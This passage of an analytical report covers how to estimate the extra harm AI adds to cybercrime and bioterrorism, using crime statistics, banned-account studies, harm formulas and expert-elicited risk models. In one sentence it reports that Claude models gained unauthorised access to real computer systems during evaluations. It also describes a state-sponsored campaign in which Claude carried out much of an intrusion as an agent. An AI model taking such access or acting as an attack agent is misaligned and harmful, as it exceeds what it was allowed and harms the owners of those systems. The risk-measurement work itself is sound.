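The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives a much smaller figure of $20.9 billion, from just over a million complaints. Most victims in its data are American, many victims never complain, and the FBI mainly counts money that went directly to criminals. The gap between $20.9 billion and $500 billion therefore doesn't mean either figure is wrong.

Lukosiute and colleagues scaled up the FBI's 2024 figure of $16.6 billion in reported losses to estimate a global total. If the rest of the world suffers losses in proportion to its economy, the total is about $630 billion if victims report 10% of losses and about $70 billion if they report 90%. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes a Consumer Federation of America estimate that American losses in 2025 were over seven times the reported amount. That estimate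 isn't an independent check, because it builds on the FBI's data.

Both totals include a lot of fraud, which accounts for 85% of the losses reported to the FBI. Much of that money went to people who tricked their victims into sending it, without having to break into a network. For ransomware, the FBI recorded 3,611 complaints and losses of only $32 million, or about $9,000 per complaint. The FBI explains that the ransomware figure normally excludes lost business, staff time and replacement equipment, and that some victims report no loss at all. An analyst who used $9,000 per attack to model ransomware attacks on hospitals would badly underestimate the harm.

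Past losses are an even poorer guide to catastrophes. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* describes a catastrophic attack on the American power grid as one that cuts power to around 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be about ten thousand times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far, so an analyst would have to extrapolate far beyond the record.

### Why recent data include AI

Crime statistics from before capable chatbots show what attackers did without them. Statistics from 2025 also include criminals who used AI, and nobody can observe what they would have done without it. Researchers can extend the earlier trend and compare it with what happened, but the FBI's figures show how unreliable that can be.

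| Year | Reported losses | Increase on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. If losses had kept growing as they did from 2020 to 2022, they would have reached about $40 billion in 2025, so an analyst who used that trend as the baseline could conclude that AI prevented $19 billion in losses. An analyst who assumed that losses would have stayed at their 2022 level could conclude that AI added $10.6 billion. Neither conclusion is reliable, because cryptocurrency scams, policing and people's willingness to report crime also changed over these years.

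GovAI's estimate combines a 2020 survey of individuals, done before capable chatbots existed, with a 2025 survey of businesses, done when criminals already had them. The $500 billion total is a reasonable guide to the scale of the problem, but it doesn't fit a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline.

The FBI now also labels complaints related to AI. In 2025 there were 22,364 of these, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* explains that these are complaints that mention AI. Victims who don't realise that a voice or message was artificial won't mention AI, while victims of a fake investment in an AI company may well do so. Even when a criminal did use AI, a phone call made without it might have fooled the same victim.

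A growing number of unskilled attackers isn't proof of uplift from AI. *Tracking the unseen* (Doyle and Moschetta, 2026) describes how "crime-as-a-service", in which specialists sell or rent out criminal tools, had already opened cybercrime to people with little technical expertise. An analyst who assumes that novices couldn't commit cybercrime before chatbots will credit AI with attacks that these tools already made possible.

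### What AI companies see

AI companies can observe what attackers ask a model to do, which crime statistics miss. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity. They matched what each account did to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to write malicious software, and only 6.5% used it to move around inside a network they had already entered.

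In the sample described in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A wide range of techniques once suggested a capable attacker, but in this sample it reveals very little. An investigator who finds traces of 18 techniques can't infer much about the attacker's skill, and so can't easily decide which baseline attacker the case represents.

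Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score based on the threat the person posed, how much the model could contribute, and the possible impact. When they removed skill from the score, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was only 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in that score. But they point out that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. The weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that skill hardly affects success.

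The measure of skill is doubtful. Claude graded it from each user's prompts and use of tools, so a beginner who pasted in an expert's code might have looked like an expert. Random errors like this would weaken any correlation with skill. The data also start in March 2025, so they can't show whether the number of techniques was a better guide to skill before AI. The claim that AI broke the link between the number of techniques and skill is plausible, but it depends on what investigators remember of earlier attackers.

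Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts that scored at least medium risk rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The sample also includes only accounts that Anthropic banned and that had enough detail to analyse, so it probably misses attackers careful enough to avoid detection and those running open-weight models on their own computers.

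### Judging the person behind an intrusion

An espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 shows more clearly what the human contributed. Anthropic calls the attacker GTG-1002 and says the operation was state-sponsored. The attacker compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and used Claude as an agent to carry out much of the work. The case received the maximum risk score of 100, though its 30 techniques were comparable to those of many medium-risk accounts.

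The operator chose the strategy, built the software that let Claude run a long series of steps, and directed the final theft of data. Claude did much of the work in between, including deciding what to examine next. The tools it used were openly available, so a list of them would not have revealed an unusually capable attacker. But the software connecting them suggests a person with real technical skill, or a team that included one.

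A state-sponsored group could probably have broken into at least some of these targets without Claude. The agent may have let the group attack more of them with fewer people, but Anthropic's account doesn't include a comparable campaign that the group ran by hand. The case is good evidence that a capable attacker can delegate much of an intrusion to AI, but weak evidence about novices, who might not have been able to build the software.

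In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. There was no malicious operator whose skill an analyst could judge, so the incidents are evidence of what the models can do, but not of how much a criminal would gain from using them.

Reports of misuse can show that some attackers use AI, which is valuable because some people doubted they would, but the reports can't establish uplift. Suppose 100 beginners use a chatbot and ten of them break into a company. Without the chatbot, perhaps none would have succeeded, or perhaps eight would have rented a tool and got in anyway. The chatbot's developer would see the same ten successes in both cases, but the uplift is ten percentage points in the first case and two in the second.

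### Records that would help

Following the same attacker over time would bring us closer to knowing what it would have done without AI. When police seize a criminal group's messages and software, they could compare its operations before and after it began using AI. They would also need to compare it with a similar group that did not adopt AI, because the group may have improved for other reasons.

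Suppose one group goes from two successful intrusions a month to six after adopting AI, while a comparable group without it goes from two to three over the same period. Comparing the first group before and after adoption suggests that AI added four intrusions a month, but subtracting the second group's increase lowers the estimate to three. Even three could be too high, because ambitious groups may adopt AI sooner and also improve faster without it. Matching groups by their earlier growth, as well as by size and type of target, would reduce this problem.

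Account bans offer another comparison. After a company closes a criminal's account, investigators could check whether that person's attacks become rarer, slower or less successful. If nothing changes, the person may have switched to another model or may never have needed the first one, and investigators would have to find out which. A company can't do this alone because it usually loses sight of the attacker when it closes the account.

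Investigators should also record failed attempts, including how far each one got and why it stopped. Defenders' logs contain many failed computer intrusions, though one attacker may appear in them as dozens of attackers. Data on biological attacks will always be sparse, and much of it would have to stay confidential. But the interviews with Aum's members show that some attackers will explain afterwards what went wrong.

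Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for indirect signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the labour fraud operations use. The last seems especially useful. If a scam centre steals the same amount with half as many workers, its output per worker has doubled, even if total losses haven't changed. Investigators would still have to check that the change is due to AI rather than a new script or an easier group of victims.

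## From one attacker to a population of attackers

Even a perfect measurement of what AI does for one attacker would leave out how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, and how much damage a success does. Analysts combine these in the expected harm per year:

H = N × a × p × h

Here N is the number of people or groups who attempt this kind of attack, a is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. The uplift in expected harm is the difference between two such products. The subscript 1 marks values with the AI system, and 0 marks the baseline:

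ΔH = (N₁ × a₁ × p₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × a₀ × p₀ × h₀)

AI can change every factor. People who lacked the skill to try may now try, which raises N. Automation lets each attacker make more attempts, better work makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and the ability to handle bigger targets increases the harm per success. Because the factors multiply, moderate changes combine into large ones. If AI raised each of the four by 50%, expected harm would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

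### When newcomers lower the average

Suppose 100 attackers make two attempts each per year and succeed 5% of the time. AI then raises their success rate to 8% and attracts 400 newcomers, who make one attempt each and succeed 2% of the time.

| Group | Attackers | Attempts | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing attackers without AI | 100 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Existing attackers with AI | 100 | 200 | 8% | 16 |
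| Newcomers with AI | 400 | 400 | 2% | 8 |
| Everyone with AI | 500 | 600 | 4% | 24 |

Successes rise from 10 to 24 while the average success rate falls from 5% to 4%, even though no attacker becomes less capable. An analyst who tracked only the success rate would wrongly conclude that AI had made attacks less effective, and would miss the 14 additional successful attacks.

The correct average success rate weights each group's rate by its number of attempts. Applying the existing attackers' 8% rate to all 600 attempts predicts 48 successes, twice the true number. Averaging success rates over people gives 3.2%, which predicts only about 19 successes.

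Newcomers may also do less damage when they succeed. If an existing attacker causes $1 million of harm per success and a newcomer causes $100,000, expected harm rises by 68%, from $10 million to $16.8 million, while the number of successes rises by 140%. The newcomers' baseline harm may not be zero, even though they made no attacks of this kind before. If some of them gave up phone fraud to become hackers, the analyst should subtract the harm their fraud used to cause.

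The difference that *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* calculates, between the risk with and without a developer's assistant, can change from month to month. An analyst who wants the uplift over a longer period has to add up the monthly differences:

U = Σₜ (H₁,ₜ − H₀,ₜ)

Suppose attackers would succeed three times a month without the assistant and five times with it. After six months, somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model, which raises the rate without the assistant to five. The assistant has then added two successes a month for six months, or 12 in total, and adds none after that. Multiplying the first month's difference by twelve would overestimate the year's total as 24.

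### A calculation for cybercrime worldwide

Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to all cybercrime. They divide the estimated $500 billion in annual damage among ten kinds of attack, each with its own number of attempts, success rate and harm per success. They then estimate what would happen if anyone could buy access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They assume that AI increases the number of attempts by between 2% and 20%, depending on the kind of attack. Three of the ten kinds show how they treat newcomers.

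| Kind of attack | Attempts without AI | Success without AI | Attempts added by AI | Success of added attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for account details | 80 million | 10% | 16 million | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | 50,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 60% | $12 billion |
| Break-ins at well-defended organisations through unknown flaws | 2,500 | 20% | 125 | 1% | $0.06 billion |

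In the last row, the added attempts succeed far less often than the existing ones. Anterola and colleagues reason that AI draws less skilled people to elite attacks and that most of them fail, as the newcomers do in the population example. For common crimes, they assume the added attempts are more successful than attempts without AI. The ten kinds together add $67.9 billion a year.

This total leaves out any improvement by existing attackers, because the calculation counts only the added attempts. In the population example, the same method would count the newcomers' eight successes but miss the original attackers' six additional successes. If existing attackers in the lower three tiers also reached the success rates that the table assumes for added attempts, they would cause another $96.5 billion of harm, bringing the total to about $164 billion. The general formula in the same paper would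 include this gain.

The inputs are also less independent than they look, because Anterola and colleagues acknowledge choosing them so that the ten products would sum to $500 billion. Many other combinations would give the same total but different estimates of uplift, so a correct total doesn't guarantee a correct uplift. For example, 50,000 ransomware attempts with a 50% success rate produce 25,000 successes, and so do 250,000 attempts with a 10% success rate. The baseline harm is the same in both cases, but if AI adds 10% more attempts, and these succeed 60% of the time, the added harm is $12 billion in the first case and $60 billion in the second.

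The 60% comes from Mythos Preview's six complete attacks in ten runs on AISI's undefended simulated network, so it is probably too high for a real company. Anterola and colleagues get 8.4%, about a seventh as much, when they instead multiply the chances of passing each step of such an attack. They leave the gap as an open question.

Elite attacks contribute little to the total. Phishing, invoice fraud and other attacks by the two least skilled tiers account for 73% of it, and a model that never completed AISI's network would still add almost $50 billion. Anterola and colleagues count no benefit from defenders' use of AI. That omission is most questionable for these common crimes, where the researchers think defenders' AI is most mature. The total would fall to $30.7 billion if defenders prevented three-quarters of the added harm from those two tiers, and to $18.25 billion if they prevented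 all of it.

To compare ways of releasing a model, the paper multiplies the added harm by an exposure factor, set at 1 for public access.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| Any customer | $67.9 billion |
| Any customer, with stronger filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |

To bring the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The $1 billion threshold comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, so the comparison with a year of small crimes is loose, as the paper says. The exposure factors are unsourced guesses.

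Anterola and colleagues therefore insist only that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion a year in harm. This would still hold if worldwide cybercrime cost $100 billion instead of $500 billion, since the added harm would then be $13.6 billion. The conclusion would be wrong only if the guesses about attempts and success rates were also far too high.

### Nine scenarios for cyberattacks

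Murray and colleagues build nine narrow scenarios rather than trying to cover all cybercrime. Each scenario is defined by an attacker on RAND's scale, a target and a type of attack.

| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Small firms and regional banks | Phishing and altered invoices |
| OC2 | Small organisations with valuable data | Data theft with bought passwords |
| OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Stealing passwords to sell |
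| OC3 | Banks, retailers and telecoms companies | Overloading an online service |
| OC3 | Small firms | Ransomware |
| OC3 | Large firms | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Regional electricity company | Sabotage |
| OC4 | Electricity company serving several states | Sabotage |
| OC5 | Weapons and aerospace contractor | Espionage |

The researchers looked for realistic, historically common attacks and included only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. A finding that AI raises the risk in most of these scenarios is therefore weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

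For each scenario, Murray and colleagues first estimate the baseline values of the four factors from police and government reports, security companies' data and past cases. One expert then reviews each baseline. The baseline assumes that attackers have either no AI or AI too weak to solve even the easiest benchmark task in the model. Most of the data come from the two or three years before the study, when, they argue, AI was of little use to attackers. They cite the fact that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks on one of the benchmarks in May 2024. But it did solve some tasks, so some attackers behind the later data may already have had a little useful help.

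They then divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, which groups attackers' techniques under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or copying data out of it. They leave out any aim if failing at it would not stop the attack, so the attacker must succeed at every remaining step. If either of two techniques would be enough for a step, an attacker with time to try both is more likely to succeed than one with time for only one.

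To account for AI, the study uses Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. Experts look at a benchmark task and estimate, for example, how likely an attacker would be to get into the network with an AI system that can solve that task and all the easier ones. The study uses these estimates to convert a benchmark score into values for the formula. Murray and colleagues report results for two levels of AI capability. The first matches the best systems of autumn 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The second can solve the hardest tasks on both.

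Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine made these estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small firms. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to give 50 best guesses, each with a highest and lowest plausible value and a degree of confidence. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated everything again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated five experts with copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each given a description of a different professional background. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

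Finally, a computer simulation combines the estimates. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values to get the expected annual loss. Repeating this many times produces a range of losses. Using one expert's values in each run keeps a pessimist's estimates together, instead of mixing one expert's high number of attackers with another's low estimate of the attackers' success.

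### Where the models find uplift

With AI at the 2025 level, expected losses rise above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest relative increase in phishing. They fall in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. With the more capable AI, overall expected losses are well above those at the 2025 level.

The uplift shows no consistent pattern by skill. These results could hardly show whether AI helps novices or experts more, because the target and the type of attack change along with the attacker. If phishing by amateurs shows more uplift than espionage by a state, the difference may come from the type of attack rather than the attacker's skill. A better test would give attackers at different skill levels the same target and method.

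The two decreases are also hard to interpret. Some of the simulated experts argued that AI could mislead a capable attacker or get in the way, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues identify a second cause in how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the average in these models is

(lowest + 4 × likeliest + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline number has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a highest value of 30, which gives an average of 6.5. A simulated expert then estimates that with AI the most likely value is 3, with a range from 2 to 4. The average falls to 3, although the most likely value has risen. The simulated experts often gave narrow, symmetrical ranges like this one even when the baseline was wide and lopsided. The decrease for espionage is therefore poor evidence that AI would have made spies less effective.

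None of the four factors contributes most to the uplift in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker never does. Murray and colleagues measure each factor's contribution by comparing the logarithms of the factors' ratios. In the population example, the number of attackers rises fivefold, attempts per attacker fall to 0.6 of their previous level and the success rate falls to 0.8 of its previous level, which gives 5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 2.4 times as many successes. This method would attribute the whole increase to the number of attackers and give the success rate a negative share, even though AI made the original attackers 1.6 times as likely to succeed.

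Something similar could be happening in the scenario with bought passwords, where the number of attacks rises more than in most other scenarios but the success rate doesn't improve at the 2025 level. An influx of weaker attackers would explain this, but so would the simulated experts' narrow ranges.

The human experts agreed much more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. The difference is partly mathematical, since a probability can't exceed 100% but a number of attackers has no obvious limit. It probably also reflects real uncertainty about what a more capable AI system would change. A few answers were odd. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every task regardless of difficulty.

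The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the humans' by less than 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when quantities are multiplied, so if three quantities were each 70% lower, their product would be 97% lower (0.3³ = 0.027). In the only scenario that both groups estimated, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be much too low.

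A few extreme answers can also dominate the human experts' average. Suppose eight experts think AI doubles the risk and one thinks it multiplies the risk by 100. The average is nearly 13, which none of them believes. In the ransomware scenario, the average increase lies above the middle half of the simulated outcomes, a sign that a few extreme values are raising it. For this reason, readers should look at the range before the average.

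### Ransomware, and whether AI opens larger targets

The baseline attacker in the ransomware scenario is a group of about ten people with roughly $1 million. They get in through a flaw in a firm's public website, copy its data, encrypt the originals and demand around $100,000. The victims have 75 to 250 employees and fairly basic defences.

The middle column below shows step probabilities that Anterola and colleagues reproduce from this scenario, used here as the baseline. The right-hand column shows invented values for an AI system that helps with the first two steps.

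| Step | Without AI | With AI (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 75% |
| Running malicious software | 50% | 70% |
| Gaining wider permissions | 70% | 70% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 90% |
| Copying it out | 85% | 85% |
| Doing the final damage | 80% | 80% |
| Whole attack | 8.4% | 14.6% |

The whole attack becomes 1.75 times as likely to succeed. If AI also leads to 20% more groups and 50% more attempts per group, expected harm becomes 3.15 times as high (1.75 × 1.2 × 1.5). The increases in groups and attempts together multiply harm by 1.8, slightly more than the increase in success does, and the experts disagreed most about the sizes of those two increases. Better estimates of the steps' probabilities alone would therefore leave much of the uncertainty in place.

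The second ransomware scenario has the same kind of attacker, but the victim is a firm with hundreds or thousands of employees, better defences and an average ransom of about $1 million. Murray and colleagues paired the two scenarios to see whether AI lets attackers move up to larger, better-defended targets, which they call *target uplift*. They found little sign of it. As AI improves, more groups attack small firms and succeed, but the number attacking large firms barely changes and their successes rise modestly.

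One sabotage scenario targets a regional electricity company with about 500,000 customers, and the other targets a company that serves seven to nine million. As AI improves, the number of attackers rises more for the larger company, but the number of successful attacks rises more for the smaller one. AI may be encouraging attackers to pursue larger targets without making them equally successful there.

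Two separate models are an awkward way to test this because neither represents an attacker who switches targets. Suppose 20 groups each extort $100,000 a year from one small firm, for a total of $2 million. AI then lets five of them switch to large firms, where each has a 50% chance of getting $1 million. The expected number of successful attacks falls from 20 to 17.5, but the expected total extorted doubles to $4 million. An analyst would need to follow the same groups across both kinds of target to see this. Murray and colleagues also call for more direct modelling.

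### Why biology resists the same treatment

Righetti's work for GovAI converts a 10-point rise in undergraduates' ability to make a pathogen into a change in bioterrorism risk. The benchmark estimates do something roughly similar for cyberattacks. According to Murray and colleagues, one of Righetti's scenarios is an epidemic started by a lone terrorist.

An invented example shows which other numbers this conversion needs. Suppose the whole population makes one serious attempt every two years, so a = 0.5. The share of attackers who can make the pathogen rises from 5% to 15%, and those who make it have a 10% chance of completing the rest of the attack. The annual chance of a successful attack then rises from 0.25% to 0.75%. If an attack kills 100,000 people, expected deaths rise from 250 to 750 a year, though in nearly every year nobody dies.

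A trial could measure only the 10-point rise, and only for students. The other numbers are guesses, and the result depends on them just as much. If attempts happen once every 20 years, the added risk is a tenth as large. If news that AI makes the attack easier doubles the number of people who try, the risk with AI doubles. An analyst can still use the calculation to find how large the guessed numbers would have to be before a given test result became alarming.

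Anterola and colleagues chose not to estimate a number for biology. They can check cybercrime estimates against breach reports and crime statistics, poor as those are. For sophisticated biological attacks, they argue, no part of the formula has been observable. There have been almost no attempts, nobody has completed the whole chain, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can make their guesses more carefully, but there are no data to test them against.

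Multiplying the probabilities of each stage can also understate the risk if the analyst ignores alternative routes. Anterola and colleagues think that attackers may have several ways to obtain materials and deliver the weapon, which would make both stages less reliable bottlenecks.

Anthropic's uplift trials come closest to covering the whole chain, but they don't measure success either. Protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the figures had no margins of error, so the differences between models may be noise.

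Anterola and colleagues instead outline a rule for future use. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. Developers would have to act if the simulation gave at least a 10% chance that AI more than doubles the probability of a successful attack. The gain would also have to come from the stages that stop attackers today, so better planning alone could not trigger the rule. The design is sensible because it targets the bottleneck, but nobody has published the estimates it needs.

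### Dependent steps, stand-in tests and missing baselines

The chance of passing a step can depend on all the earlier ones, but Murray and colleagues ask experts to consider only the step just before. They argue that this is enough because an attack that has reached that step must have succeeded at the ones before it, and because a shared benchmark score accounts for some of what the steps have in common. The first argument holds if the experts take those earlier successes into account when they make their estimates. The second accounts for differences between AI systems but not for differences in the attackers' own skill.

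The models also treat each step as either a success or a failure, so a break-in that alerts the security team counts the same as one that doesn't. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest modelling partial success, but that would require more estimates from experts who already had to make 50.

Steps in different scenarios can also depend on each other. A criminal who steals passwords may sell them to a ransomware group. If an analyst counts the ransom as harm in both the password-theft and ransomware scenarios, adding the two overstates the total. Murray and colleagues propose linking the scenario models into a chain. For now, they warn against treating their nine scenarios as an estimate of all cyber risk.

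Phishing has the largest uplift of any scenario at the 2025 level, but neither benchmark tests whether an AI system can deceive people. The phishing result therefore rests almost entirely on the simulated experts' general knowledge of what chatbots can do. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a suitable benchmark. They defend benchmarks in general, arguing that anyone can repeat them and that experts can use them to think about systems that don't exist yet, which no trial can include. Researchers also couldn't realistically recruit a state's best hackers for a trial.

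A benchmark also stops being useful once AI systems solve every task in it, because the factors tied to it then stay the same however much the systems improve. Anterola and colleagues report that the best score on Cybench was about 93% by July 2026, and they rejected it as an indicator for that reason. They prefer AISI's simulated network, which tests a whole chain of steps.

Some attacks have no baseline. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody does this today, an analyst has to guess the new numbers of attackers and attempts directly. They consider this a different problem from estimating a relative change, and say that kinds of attack nobody has yet imagined would need yet another method. A model built from past crimes will therefore tend to miss the cases where AI changes the most.

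The models also leave out defenders' response to AI, because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. A further assumption is that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system. Both choices raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the estimates by the chance that an attacker gets such access. This would be an easy improvement, but no one can currently measure that chance.

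The numbers rest on so many guesses that they could seem more precise than they are. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and recommend using them only to compare risks and set priorities. They argue for publishing the figures anyway because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. This is a good argument. For example, the worldwide cybercrime calculation leaves out improvement by existing attackers, and nobody could have noticed that if the published estimate had been only that AI "significantly" increases the harm.

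### When one person can make a thousand attempts

The formula multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes. This works well when the number of attempts depends on how much time people have, but with AI agents, the limit may be money. Suppose one of the 100 original attackers spends $150,000 on agents, enough for 1,000 attempts at $150 each. If 2% of them work, that attacker succeeds 20 times, twice as many as the whole population did without AI. The average number of attempts per attacker rises from 2 to about 12, even though the other 99 have changed nothing.

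An analyst who asked experts for the typical number of attempts would miss this person. The analyst would do better to estimate how much attackers are willing to spend, how unevenly that spending is distributed, and what an attempt costs. Anterola and colleagues agree that the number of attacks may come to depend more on AI's capabilities than on the number of attackers, and they therefore consider their own estimates of attack volume too low.

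Attackers still face limits when attempts are cheap. The simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' study expected only moderate growth in attempts per attacker, partly because more attacks attract more police attention and need more infrastructure. Criminals also have to negotiate with victims and collect the money. The number of vulnerable targets is another limit. If only 15 organisations are vulnerable to this attack, 1,000 attempts can't produce 20 victims, so an analyst who models attacks by agents also has to estimate how many vulnerable targets remain.
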